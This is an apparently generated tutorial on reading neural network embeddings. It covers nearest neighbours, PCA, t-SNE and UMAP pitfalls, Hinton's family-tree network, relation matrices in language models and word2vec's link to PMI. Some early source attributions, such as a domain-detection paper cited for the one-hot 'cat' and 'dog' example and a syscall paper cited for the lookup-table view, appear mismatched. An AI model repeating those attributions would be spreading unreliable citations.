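# Reading a Model's Learned Embeddings to See How It Represents Entities, Relations and Tasks

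## What an embedding is and how people examine one

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network uses to represent one item, such as a word, a person, a month of the year or a square on a game board. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the network's other weights, to improve its predictions. Items that call for similar predictions tend to end up with similar vectors, so people often compare a network's vectors to find out what it has learned. The distances, angles and shapes among the vectors are called their geometry, and examining it is called embedding inspection. People have done this since at least 1986, when they examined a small network trained on two family trees, and they now do it with language models whose vectors have thousands of coordinates each.

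### From a one-hot code to a learned vector

A network computes with numbers, so a name like "Anna" needs a numerical code before the network can process it. The simplest is a one-hot code, in which the input has one unit per item, the current item's unit is 1, and every other unit is 0. With four items, the third has the code (0, 0, 1, 0). Any two codes differ in exactly two places, so all pairs are the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2}$, and at right angles. In the example from *Detecting Algorithmically Generated Domains Using a GCNN-LSTM Hybrid Neural Network* (2022), "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "book". This helps anyone who later inspects the network, because the code contains no hint about which items belong together, so any similarity that appears afterwards came from training or from chance.

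The first layer then multiplies the one-hot code by a matrix of weights, $\mathbf{E}$, with one row per item and one column per coordinate of the embedding. Since all but one of the inputs are zero, the multiplication just copies out a row. *On Improving Deep Learning Trace Analysis with System Call Arguments* (2021) accordingly describes the matrix as a lookup table. With four items and two coordinates apiece, for instance:

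$$
\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{bmatrix}
= \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The result is the embedding of item three. Most software skips the multiplication and fetches the row. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) sets out formally how the two operations are equivalent.

Training shapes the rows through gradient descent, which adjusts each weight after a prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error. A row whose input is zero receives no correction, so an example about Anna alone changes only Anna's row. The later layers, which all the items share, receive information about Anna only through that row. If Anna and Beth have the same correct answers in most examples, the corrections push their rows towards positions that the later layers treat alike. The embedding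 usually has far fewer coordinates than there are items, which encourages this grouping because the network cannot give each item its own axis. However, a network with spare capacity can memorise its examples without arranging the rows in any orderly way.

The row of $\mathbf{E}$ is an input embedding, and it stays fixed once training ends. In a language model the word "bank" has the same input embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. An activation is a vector that the network computes at some later layer for a given input, and there the two sentences part ways, since the layers mix in information from the surrounding words. The distinction matters in practice. An analyst can read a table of input embeddings straight out of the weights, without running the model at all. To study activations one has to choose sentences, a layer and a position in the text, and often to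 average over many sentences, and each of those choices can alter the picture. (Many writers use "embedding" for activations too, and statisticians use it for the flat maps described below.)

### Four people in two dimensions

Suppose a network has learned two-dimensional embeddings for four people: Anna at (1, 2), her daughter Beth at (2, 4), Carl at (2, 1) and his son Dan at (3, 3). There are two common ways to compare a pair. One is the ordinary straight-line distance. The other is cosine similarity,

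$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

| Pair | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Beth | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Anna and Carl | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Anna and Dan | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| Beth and Carl | 3.00 | 0.80 |
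| Beth and Dan | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| Carl and Dan | 2.24 | 0.95 |

The two measures give different answers about who is most like Anna. Carl, who belongs to her generation, is closest by distance, while Beth, who belongs to her family, is most similar by cosine. Both answers are valid, but analysts often prefer cosine when vector length varies with something uninteresting, such as how often a word appears in the training text.

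We can also subtract one person's vector from another's. Beth minus Anna is (1, 2), and so is Dan minus Carl. In this example, adding (1, 2) to a parent's vector gives the child's vector, so the relation itself has a vector. The match could easily be a coincidence with only two pairs, but coincidence could not explain twenty matching pairs in a hundred dimensions.

It is tempting to ask what the first coordinate "means". Usually there is no answer: *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) makes the general point that single elements of a learned vector lack a clear meaning, and a line of algebra shows why. Let the next layer multiply the embedding by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$. For any invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$,

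$$(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{A})(\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{W}) = \mathbf{E}\mathbf{W},$$

so a network with the embeddings $\mathbf{E}\mathbf{A}$ and suitably adjusted weights gives exactly the same outputs. Rotations are one case, and they are harmless, because they leave distances and cosines alone. Stretching does not. Multiply everyone's first coordinate by 4, and divide the matching weights in $\mathbf{W}$ by 4. Beth is now at (8, 4) and Carl at (8, 1), a distance of 3, while Dan and Anna are both more than 4 away from Beth. Carl has gone from being Beth's farthest neighbour to her nearest, and the network behaves exactly as before. The parent-to-child step survives: it is (4, 2) for both families. Which of these equivalent versions a network ends up with depends on its starting weights and on any penalty that training puts on large ones.

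### Nearest neighbours and principal components

With real embeddings, the simplest tool is still a list of nearest neighbours, made by computing one item's distance or cosine similarity to all the others, sorting the results and keeping the top ten. The list uses every coordinate, so there is no projection to distort it. However, it covers only the item's immediate neighbourhood, and it always returns ten names, even for an item with no close relatives. Distances in high dimensions also tend to bunch together, and the first neighbour may be hardly closer than the hundredth, so it helps to print the distances next to the names.

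Principal component analysis (PCA) gives an overview of the data. As Dyer and Kording (2023) define it in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, the first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. To plot the data in two dimensions, the analyst subtracts the average vector from every item and uses the first two components as axes.

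For the four people the first component points along (0.29, 0.96) and accounts for 76% of the variance. Along it Carl sits at −1.44, Anna at −0.77, Dan at 0.77 and Beth at 1.44: parents on one side, children on the other. The second component puts Anna and Beth on the negative side and Carl and Dan on the positive, which separates the families. Neither attribute was a coordinate of the original vectors, and PCA recovered both. (I.e. it found better axes. Real data seldom oblige so neatly, because nothing forces the direction of greatest variance to coincide with a humanly interesting attribute.)

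PCA plots use the two-dimensional linear projection that preserves the most variance in the data. This projection can shrink distances but never enlarge them, so two points far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full space, but points that overlap in the plot may not be close. The share of variance preserved differs widely between datasets. In a review of these methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each converted by a language model into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blur. For cells from the mouse cortex, they held 49.1%, and three major classes of cell stood out. Careful analysts report this percentage and also look at the third and fourth components.

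Finding structure that was never there is a worse hazard than missing real structure. Dyer and Kording illustrate it with three data sets that have identical principal components: an oval cloud, a group of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. They also discuss a result by Shinn on signals that vary smoothly over time or space. PCA turns these signals into components that oscillate, although nothing in the underlying process does. Plotting two of these components against each other produces a curve. Related methods bend ordered data into horseshoes that, as de Bodt and colleagues warn, may have no scientific meaning. An arc or loop in the embeddings of ordered items, such as years, may therefore come from the method, though the smooth ordering behind it may be real.

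### Neighbour-preserving maps: t-SNE and UMAP

When two principal components account for only a few percent of the variance, people usually turn to methods that try to keep neighbours together rather than preserve distances. The two dominant ones are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, lay out how t-SNE works. For each point $x_i$ it computes how strongly every other point counts as a neighbour:

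$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The procedure tunes it so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the user sets under the name of perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. It then averages $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ and rescales, which gives one weight $P_{ij}$ per pair. Next it places a point $y_i$ on the plane for each item and computes a similar set of weights there, with $Q_{ij}$ proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)$. Finally it shifts the points about by gradient descent to reduce

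$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

This sum becomes large when true neighbours end up far apart on the map. It increases much less when points that are not neighbours end up close together, and the exact distance between two remote groups barely affects it.

*Understanding UMAP*, by Coenen and Pearce, describes how UMAP first builds a graph of the data. It extends a radius from each point, based on the distance to that point's *n*th nearest neighbour, and links points whose radii overlap. Links weaken as the radius grows, but every point stays linked to at least its closest neighbour. UMAP then arranges the points on a plane so that their graph resembles the original one. The user sets the number of neighbours (low values favour fine detail, high values the broad layout) and the minimum distance between points on the map. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than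 t-SNE does, which produces tighter, more separate-looking clusters.

Both methods work well for their intended purpose. De Bodt and colleagues got distinct clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics from the Wikipedia paragraphs that PCA blurred. But people run into trouble when they read these clusters like places on a geographical map.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, demonstrated the problem on data whose true shape they knew. They made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. The method evens out density by design, because $\sigma_i$ is larger in sparse regions and smaller in dense ones. They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the gaps looked about right, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant.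 With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave the right gaps. When they ran t-SNE on 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, the map showed pronounced clumps at a perplexity of 2. Coenen and Pearce give the same warnings for UMAP. They say its broad layout is often better than that of t-SNE, but cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are still meaningless.

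Bergam and colleagues proved formally what the demonstrations showed. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 100 between them, a tenfold difference in distance. Adding 10,000 to each makes the distances 100.005 and 100.5. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE still shows the same two clearly separated groups. The paper proves that for any clustered data set, there is another with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps. This second data set needs many dimensions, but embeddings also have many dimensions, and their distances tend to be similar anyway. However, independent noise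 in many dimensions also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so the property that lets t-SNE exaggerate clusters may also let it show real clusters despite noise.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. The same three researchers sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters vanished from the map, because that point had become the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Adding 220 such points to language-model vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles could halve a standard score of how well the map separates the topics. t-SNE also places far-off outliers among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 users' financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

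Researchers dispute how serious these problems are, most sharply in biology, where such maps of cells are very common. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity stayed above 0.7, equivalent to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. The ranking of which cell types lie near which also correlated with the true ranking at only 0.4 or less. They concluded that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploration. To illustrate this, they used a program that fits any data set to the outline of an elephant and preserves distances about as well as t-SNE.

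Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours correctly predicted its type more than 90% of the time, against less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell-type labels came from earlier clustering of the same kind of data, which might have favoured methods that emphasise clusters, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and got the same result. The two camps disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, since Lause and colleagues also found that the maps preserved fewer than 40% of exact neighbours. Most of a point's neighbours on the map belong to the correct group but are not its nearest neighbours in the original data, so the maps can be used to spot groups but not to measure them.

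Researchers have been slow to apply these lessons. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps for visual analysis. Seventy-five used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often to compare the distances between clusters or their densities, tasks for which PCA is the better choice. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Based on a user study, the review lists finding outliers as a task t-SNE does well. This seems to conflict with the fraud example, so it is safer to look for outliers in the original vectors.

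### Probes, interventions and three questions

Two other tools don't rely on a picture. One is a probe, a small model that an analyst trains to predict a chosen property from another network's activations. It is often just a weighted sum of coordinates. For the four people, the rule "a child if the second coordinate exceeds 2.5" is a probe for generation, and it classifies all four correctly. With real data, the analyst fits the probe on some items and scores it on others. A high score means that the information can be recovered from the activations. Determining whether it means anything more requires extra controls, as work on an Othello-playing model shows.

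In an intervention, researchers change an activation and measure how the output changes. For example, they might pause the network while it processes a question about Carl, add the parent-to-child step (1, 2) to Carl's vector, and let the remaining layers run. If the network then gives the answers it gives for Dan, the later layers respond to that step. If the answers don't change, the arithmetic played no part in answering, at least for that question. A poorly chosen edit can also break the computation, so a fair test includes steps of the same length in random directions.

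These tools serve three questions, and it pays to put them to any claim about what a network's embeddings reveal.

A picture can suggest that an embedding has some structure, but researchers should test this with measurements in the full embedding space. They can measure how close the difference vectors are to being equal, or how much of the variance lies in the plane of a supposed circle. They can also check whether the pattern holds for items they hadn't looked at when they first noticed it. If the claim is about what such networks generally learn, the structure should also appear in a second network trained from different random weights.

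The analyst's method can create a pattern that the model did not learn, as with the clumps in random noise and the waves in smooth data. The usual check is to run the same procedure on something that cannot contain the structure, such as shuffled labels or an untrained copy of the network, and see whether the pattern still appears. The pattern could come from the plotting method or from earlier choices, such as using twelve month names and averaging over hand-written sentences.

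Geometry alone cannot show whether the model uses a pattern in its embeddings, however clean the pattern is. Stretching one axis made Carl Beth's nearest neighbour instead of her farthest without changing any output, because the outputs depend on the vectors together with the weights applied to them. Finding out whether the model uses the pattern requires interventions or a direct study of those weights.

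## A network that learned two family trees

Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) trained a network on two family trees. In earlier demonstrations that networks could generalise sensibly, the experimenter had given similar concepts similar patterns of activity. Hinton instead started from one-hot codes, and the network learned the patterns during training.

### Two families and 104 facts

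The data describe two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. The other two members are Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles.

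Each fact links a person to one or more relatives through one of twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives the person and the relationship, and has to produce the relatives. Only 104 of the 288 possible pairs of a person and a relationship have an answer (Colin has no wife, for example). Hinton trained the network on 100 of these and kept four for testing.

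The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. The person units feed a group of 6 units, and the relationship units feed a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds another layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Above the input layer, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_j}}$$

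This makes 576 connections for 100 training facts, which is more than enough capacity to memorise them. Narrowing 24 person inputs to 6 units doesn't prevent memorising, because even five on-or-off units could give each of the 24 people a different code.

### Colin's aunts

For the question of who Colin's aunts are, only the input units for Colin and has-aunt have the value 1. Each of the six person units receives the weight on its connection from Colin's input and squeezes it. The six results are Colin's embedding. The other half of the network turns has-aunt into six numbers in the same way.

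The central layer combines information about the person and the relationship. Hinton called the useful combinations micro-inferences. In his example, a central unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, as has-husband does. That unit then activates another that marks the answer as old. For Colin, a similar inference would lead from "youngest generation" and "has-aunt" to "middle generation".

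The next six units have to describe the answer well enough for the output layer to pick it out. "English, female, middle generation" is not enough, because it fits Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria, so some further distinction must exclude Victoria, who is Colin's mother. The network can give two answers at once because each output unit has its own value between 0 and 1, and after training the units for Margaret and Jennifer were both strongly active. After 1,500 passes through the training set, the network answered all 100 facts correctly, with every correct output above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2.

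### What the person units encoded

To see what the network had learned, Hinton drew the weights from the 24 person inputs to each of the six units in the next layer, placing each English person above their Italian counterpart. Three of the units were easy to interpret. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded a person's branch of the family. No training example mentioned generations or branches, but both make the patterns in the facts easier to express.

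Most units other than unit 1 ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar embeddings. This let the network store much of what the two trees have in common only once. The network's outputs also suggest this sharing. On all four held-out facts, the output unit for the correct person's counterpart in the other family became slightly active too. Hinton did not intervene on individual units, but we would expect such errors if the later layers used the shared encoding, since those layers received information about the first person, such as Colin, only through those six units.

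None of the six person units encoded sex, even though the network has to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton's explanation was that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units did nothing but predict it. The sex of the first person therefore adds no useful information. A network could give Christopher and Penelope identical embeddings and still answer every question in the data about them, because has-wife would lead from the shared vector to Penelope and has-husband to Christopher. Hinton noted that including a neutral word such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex. So an embedding records the differences that help with the training task, and it can lack a property that the network handles correctly elsewhere.

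Single units are rarely this easy to read, because a network can often rotate or stretch its embeddings without changing any output. In this network, rotation would change the output, because each unit applies the squeezing function to its own total before passing it on. Hinton also used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, shrinking each weight by 0.2% after every update. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error shrank toward zero, so after long training the size of a weight indicated how useful it was. (Without decay, the network needed only 573 passes to reach negligible error.) Weight decay sometimes splits one job between two units with half-sized weights, because $2(w/2)^2$ is less than $w^2$. Two similar units in such a network therefore don't indicate that their feature is twice as important.

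### Four held-out facts

Hinton ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four held-out facts right and the other got three, counting an answer as right only if the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. This is well above chance. A learner that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done badly, because the training facts never paired the first person in a test question with the correct answer.

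The test was tiny, though. Seven successes in eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%, and that range assumes eight independent trials, whereas the two runs seem to have used the same four facts. The unit labels come from inspecting one network by eye. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find such features without help, but measuring how reliably it finds them and how far the generalisation extends would have taken more runs and more held-out facts.

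*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) gives a less favourable assessment than the original figures. It reports that the 1986 network and a similar one from 1996 typically made one or two errors with only four cases held out, and that the 1986 network had trouble when more were held out. It also points out that the 1986 network learned one code for a person in the question and another for the same person in the answer, and that nothing guaranteed the two codes would use the same features.

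### Relations as matrices

Their replacement, Linear Relational Embedding, gives each person a single vector for both roles and each relationship a square matrix. It answers a question by multiplying the person's vector by the relationship's matrix and finding the person whose vector is nearest the result. If $\mathbf{a}$ is Colin's vector and $\mathbf{R}$ is the matrix for "aunt", then $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{a}$ should be close to the vectors for Margaret and Jennifer. Some later methods add a fixed vector for each relationship instead.

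Training cannot simply minimise the distance between $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{a}$ and the correct vector $\mathbf{b}$, because shrinking everything to zero would achieve that perfectly. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised

$$G = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{K_c} \log \frac{\exp(-\lVert \mathbf{R}_c\mathbf{a}_c - \mathbf{b}_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{i} \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{R}_c\mathbf{a}_c - \mathbf{v}_i\rVert^2)},$$

where $c$ runs over the facts and $\mathbf{v}_i$ over all the people. The fraction is large only if the result is closer to the right person than to anyone else. $K_c$ is the number of correct answers to the question, so that Colin's two aunts count half each.

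With three dimensions per person, the method learned both trees completely. It used 180 numbers, less than a third of the number of connections in the 1986 network. The data were Hinton's 104 facts, which became 112 because two aunts or uncles now counted as two facts. The English and Italian vectors formed two separate groups, symmetric about the origin. When Paccanaro and Hinton multiplied Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt", the result lay 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, his two aunts, and 3.06 from the next closest person. The method also got 12 held-out facts right, even when those included both facts about Colin's aunts. This required learning what "aunt" does from other people's relatives, and Colin's position from his other relatives.

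They also tried six neutral relationships, such as spouse, child and sibling, which bears on Hinton's remark about sex. These words don't reveal which partner is the answer, so the embeddings have to distinguish the two. In two dimensions Christopher and Penelope ended up with identical vectors, as did Colin and Charlotte. Identical vectors work for many relationships, because Christopher and Penelope have the same children, and Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, aunts and uncles. But they also meant that the vector for Christopher's spouse was the same as his own. Together with some crowding within each family, this caused 14 errors in 112. In three dimensions there were no errors, which is possible only if the members of each couple have different vectors.

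Paccanaro and Hinton then used one author's real family tree, with 49 people and 644 facts. One model, trained on all the facts with six-dimensional vectors, got 635 right. One coordinate of its vectors encoded generation. It was negative for the first, third and fifth generations and positive for the second and fourth, and its magnitude shrank further down the tree. Someone looking for an axis that ran smoothly from old to young could easily miss this pattern. A matrix can produce it by multiplying by a negative fraction at each step, as in −8, 4, −2, 1, −0.5.

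### Relation matrices in language models

Paccanaro and Hinton designed their model to represent relationships as matrices. Language models aren't designed that way, but training may produce something similar. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they looked for one matrix and one constant vector that would convert the activation for a subject ("Miles Davis") into the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"). They estimated the matrix from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the subject's activation altered the final activation. Then they counted how often the matrix and vector gave the same answer as the full model.

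For 48% of the relations it did so for most subjects. A constant vector with no matrix worked less well. Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the matrix to calculate what to add to the vector for Miles Davis to change the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". Edits of this kind could change the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses the information in these vectors. There was no such evidence for the family-tree networks.

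Family relationships are among the worst cases for the shortcut. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the model OLMo-3-7B, the shortcut matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. What the model was inclined to say about each subject after the words "is known for" predicted much of the variation in this match rate across 28 relations, without using the relation itself (a rank correlation of 0.74). The model rarely mentions fathers. In two short free continuations about each subject, it named the father for 11% of people and the country for 96% of cities. Almost everyone also has a different father, so there are hundreds of possible answers, and the shortcut did even worse for fathers than predicted.

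Even where the matrices work, they may not represent relations in the sense Paccanaro and Hinton intended. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. The matrices for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a character trait were partly interchangeable. The researchers concluded that a matrix extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, that the subject's vector already contains. The matrix for "aunt" in the family-tree model does more, because it has to map each person to particular other people.

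The results also depend on the method and the model. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe instead of a matrix estimated from eight examples. The probe detected linear relations that the older method missed, but how well it worked varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also trained probes on larger sets of facts and tested them on new subjects. For facts about people, the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank reached 0.69, where 1 would mean the correct answer always came first.

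### The Kennedy family

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) studied how networks represent three real families: the Kennedys, the Nehru-Gandhis and the Rothschilds. They began with small networks that, unlike Hinton's, take the embeddings of two people and give the probability of each possible relationship between them.

When the only relationship was "descendant of", the embeddings formed a cone pattern in two dimensions, with all of a person's descendants inside a wedge of fixed shape whose tip was at that person. When the networks had to learn 18 relationships, from father and mother to brother-in-law, most of the embeddings encoded both generation and gender. The difference from Hinton's 1986 network is probably due to the change of task. His network received the word "father" or "mother" as part of the question, whereas these networks must choose between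 the two words, and only the embeddings contain the information needed to choose correctly.

To study language models, Baek and colleagues gave them prompts asking whether one Kennedy was a given relation of another, and took the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the first person's name. They report that the first principal component often encoded gender and that later components held some information about generation. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-70B, they used only the part of the tree that the model could answer questions about. After a fitted, nearly linear adjustment, the model's Kennedy vectors worked better than random ones in the small networks' decoders.

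The match with the small networks is suggestive, but the evidence for the gender component is thin. Baek and colleagues do not report its share of variance or say how many models they mean by "often". The component could also have a simpler source in the first names, since a model can tell that Rose is a woman's name without knowing anything about the Kennedys. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) derived a gender direction in each of four language models and checked it by predicting the gender associated with first names from the models' vectors. A useful control would be to give the same first names to unrelated people and see whether the component remained. First names are a weaker explanation for the generation component, though they do go in and out of fashion and so may hint at a person's generation.

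Nobody appears to have repeated the Kennedy measurement in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest follow-up, *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four types of small network to answer questions about parents, grandparents and siblings in an artificial family tree of 127 members. Only one type showed a recognisable tree in its first two principal components. It was a simple layered network with a modified training objective, which scores each answer by its distance from the network's final activation. Under the usual objective, a network can always reduce its error by enlarging its weights, but the modified objective has a finite best position for each answer. Hinton had dealt with a similar problem by treating any output above 0.8 as good enough. The other three types may still have encoded the tree across more of their 16 dimensions.

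*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) examines the other half of Hinton's result, the shared encoding of two matching structures. It compares how the model Gemma 2 represents 18 water words, from "ice" to "steam", and temperatures in Celsius. The researchers took the differences between pairs of vectors in each set, such as icy water to boiling water and 1 °C to 100 °C, and tested whether differences that were similar to each other among the words were also similar among the temperatures. The two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled. However, each word difference was almost at right angles to the corresponding temperature difference, with an average cosine of 0.07. The two sets therefore share only their internal arrangement, whereas Hinton's English and Italian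 families also had similar vectors. One likely reason is that Hinton's network had to fit both families into the same six units, while Gemma 2 has 2,304 coordinates and much less need to reuse them.

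## Relations as arithmetic on vectors: words and knowledge graphs

Paccanaro and Hinton gave every family relationship its own matrix. Representing a relationship as a single vector to add, like the parent-to-child step for Anna, Beth, Carl and Dan, takes fewer numbers. In 2013, researchers reported that the vectors of a program called word2vec seemed to represent more than a dozen relations this way, although nobody had trained them to. The same year, a method for databases of facts was designed to represent relations by addition.

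### How word2vec learns from co-occurrence

Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues developed word2vec at Google. It learns a vector of typically 100 to 1,000 numbers for each word, and its only evidence is which words appear near each other. In the most common version, a window slides along the text, and each word forms a pair with every other word in the window, for example the five words on either side. Training mixes these real pairs with pairs of words drawn at random, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart. It does so through the dot product of two vectors, one for the central word and one for its neighbour. (Each word has a separate vector for its appearances as a neighbour, which most people discard after training.)

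Let $P_i$ be the share of the text that word $i$ makes up, $P_{ij}$ the share of nearby pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$, and $x$ the dot product of their vectors. With one random pair for every real one, this combination of words adds

$$-P_{ij}\log\sigma(x) - P_iP_j\log\sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

to the training error. The first term falls as $x$ grows and the second rises. They balance where $P_{ij}(1-\sigma(x)) = P_iP_j\,\sigma(x)$, which rearranges to

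$$x = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in 2014. Suppose "king" makes up one word in 10,000 and "crown" one in 50,000. If words were arranged at random, one in 500 million pairs of nearby words would be these two. If the real figure is one in 5 million, they occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

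No set of word vectors can match every PMI value. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but 10,000 vectors of 300 numbers have only 3 million numbers to fit them. Training can therefore only approximate the PMI values. A least-squares fit to those values does much worse on analogies than the trained vectors do, because word pairs that almost never occur together have large negative PMI values, and the fit uses most of its capacity on them.

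Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a slightly simplified training objective. The simplified version fits a tamer relative of the PMI matrix,

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

For words that occur together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, this gives 0.40, while the PMI is 0.41. The two values differ much more at the extremes. "King" and "crown" would get 1.96 instead of 4.6, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

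The learned vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that the matrix merely rescales when it multiplies the list, and the rescaling factor, the eigenvalue, measures how much of the matrix's pattern the list accounts for. A $d$-dimensional embedding consists of the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

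$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu},$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the word's entry in eigenvector $\mu$ and $\lambda_\mu$ the (positive) eigenvalue. The solution is unique only up to a rotation. Training acquires the eigenvectors one after another, and on Wikipedia each of the top ones corresponded to a recognisable topic. The proof covers the simplified objective, but in experiments Karkada and colleagues found that ordinary word2vec went through very similar stages and ended with very similar vectors.

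The geometry of word2vec is therefore a compressed table of word counts, so a pattern in the vectors should have a counterpart in the counts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) looked for such a counterpart using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The average value of $M^\star$ was positive for words close together in the tree and fell quickly towards zero with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same eigenvector result to derive the circles and curves that representations of months and years form.

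### King, man, woman, queen

The best-known claim about word vectors is that king − man + woman ≈ queen. Adding the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "king" should give approximately the vector for "queen". Mikolov and colleagues turned this into a benchmark of 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Only 506 of the questions concern gender. The largest category has 4,524 questions pairing the world's capitals with their countries, and others cover currencies, plurals and verb forms. To answer a question, a program computes the sum and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

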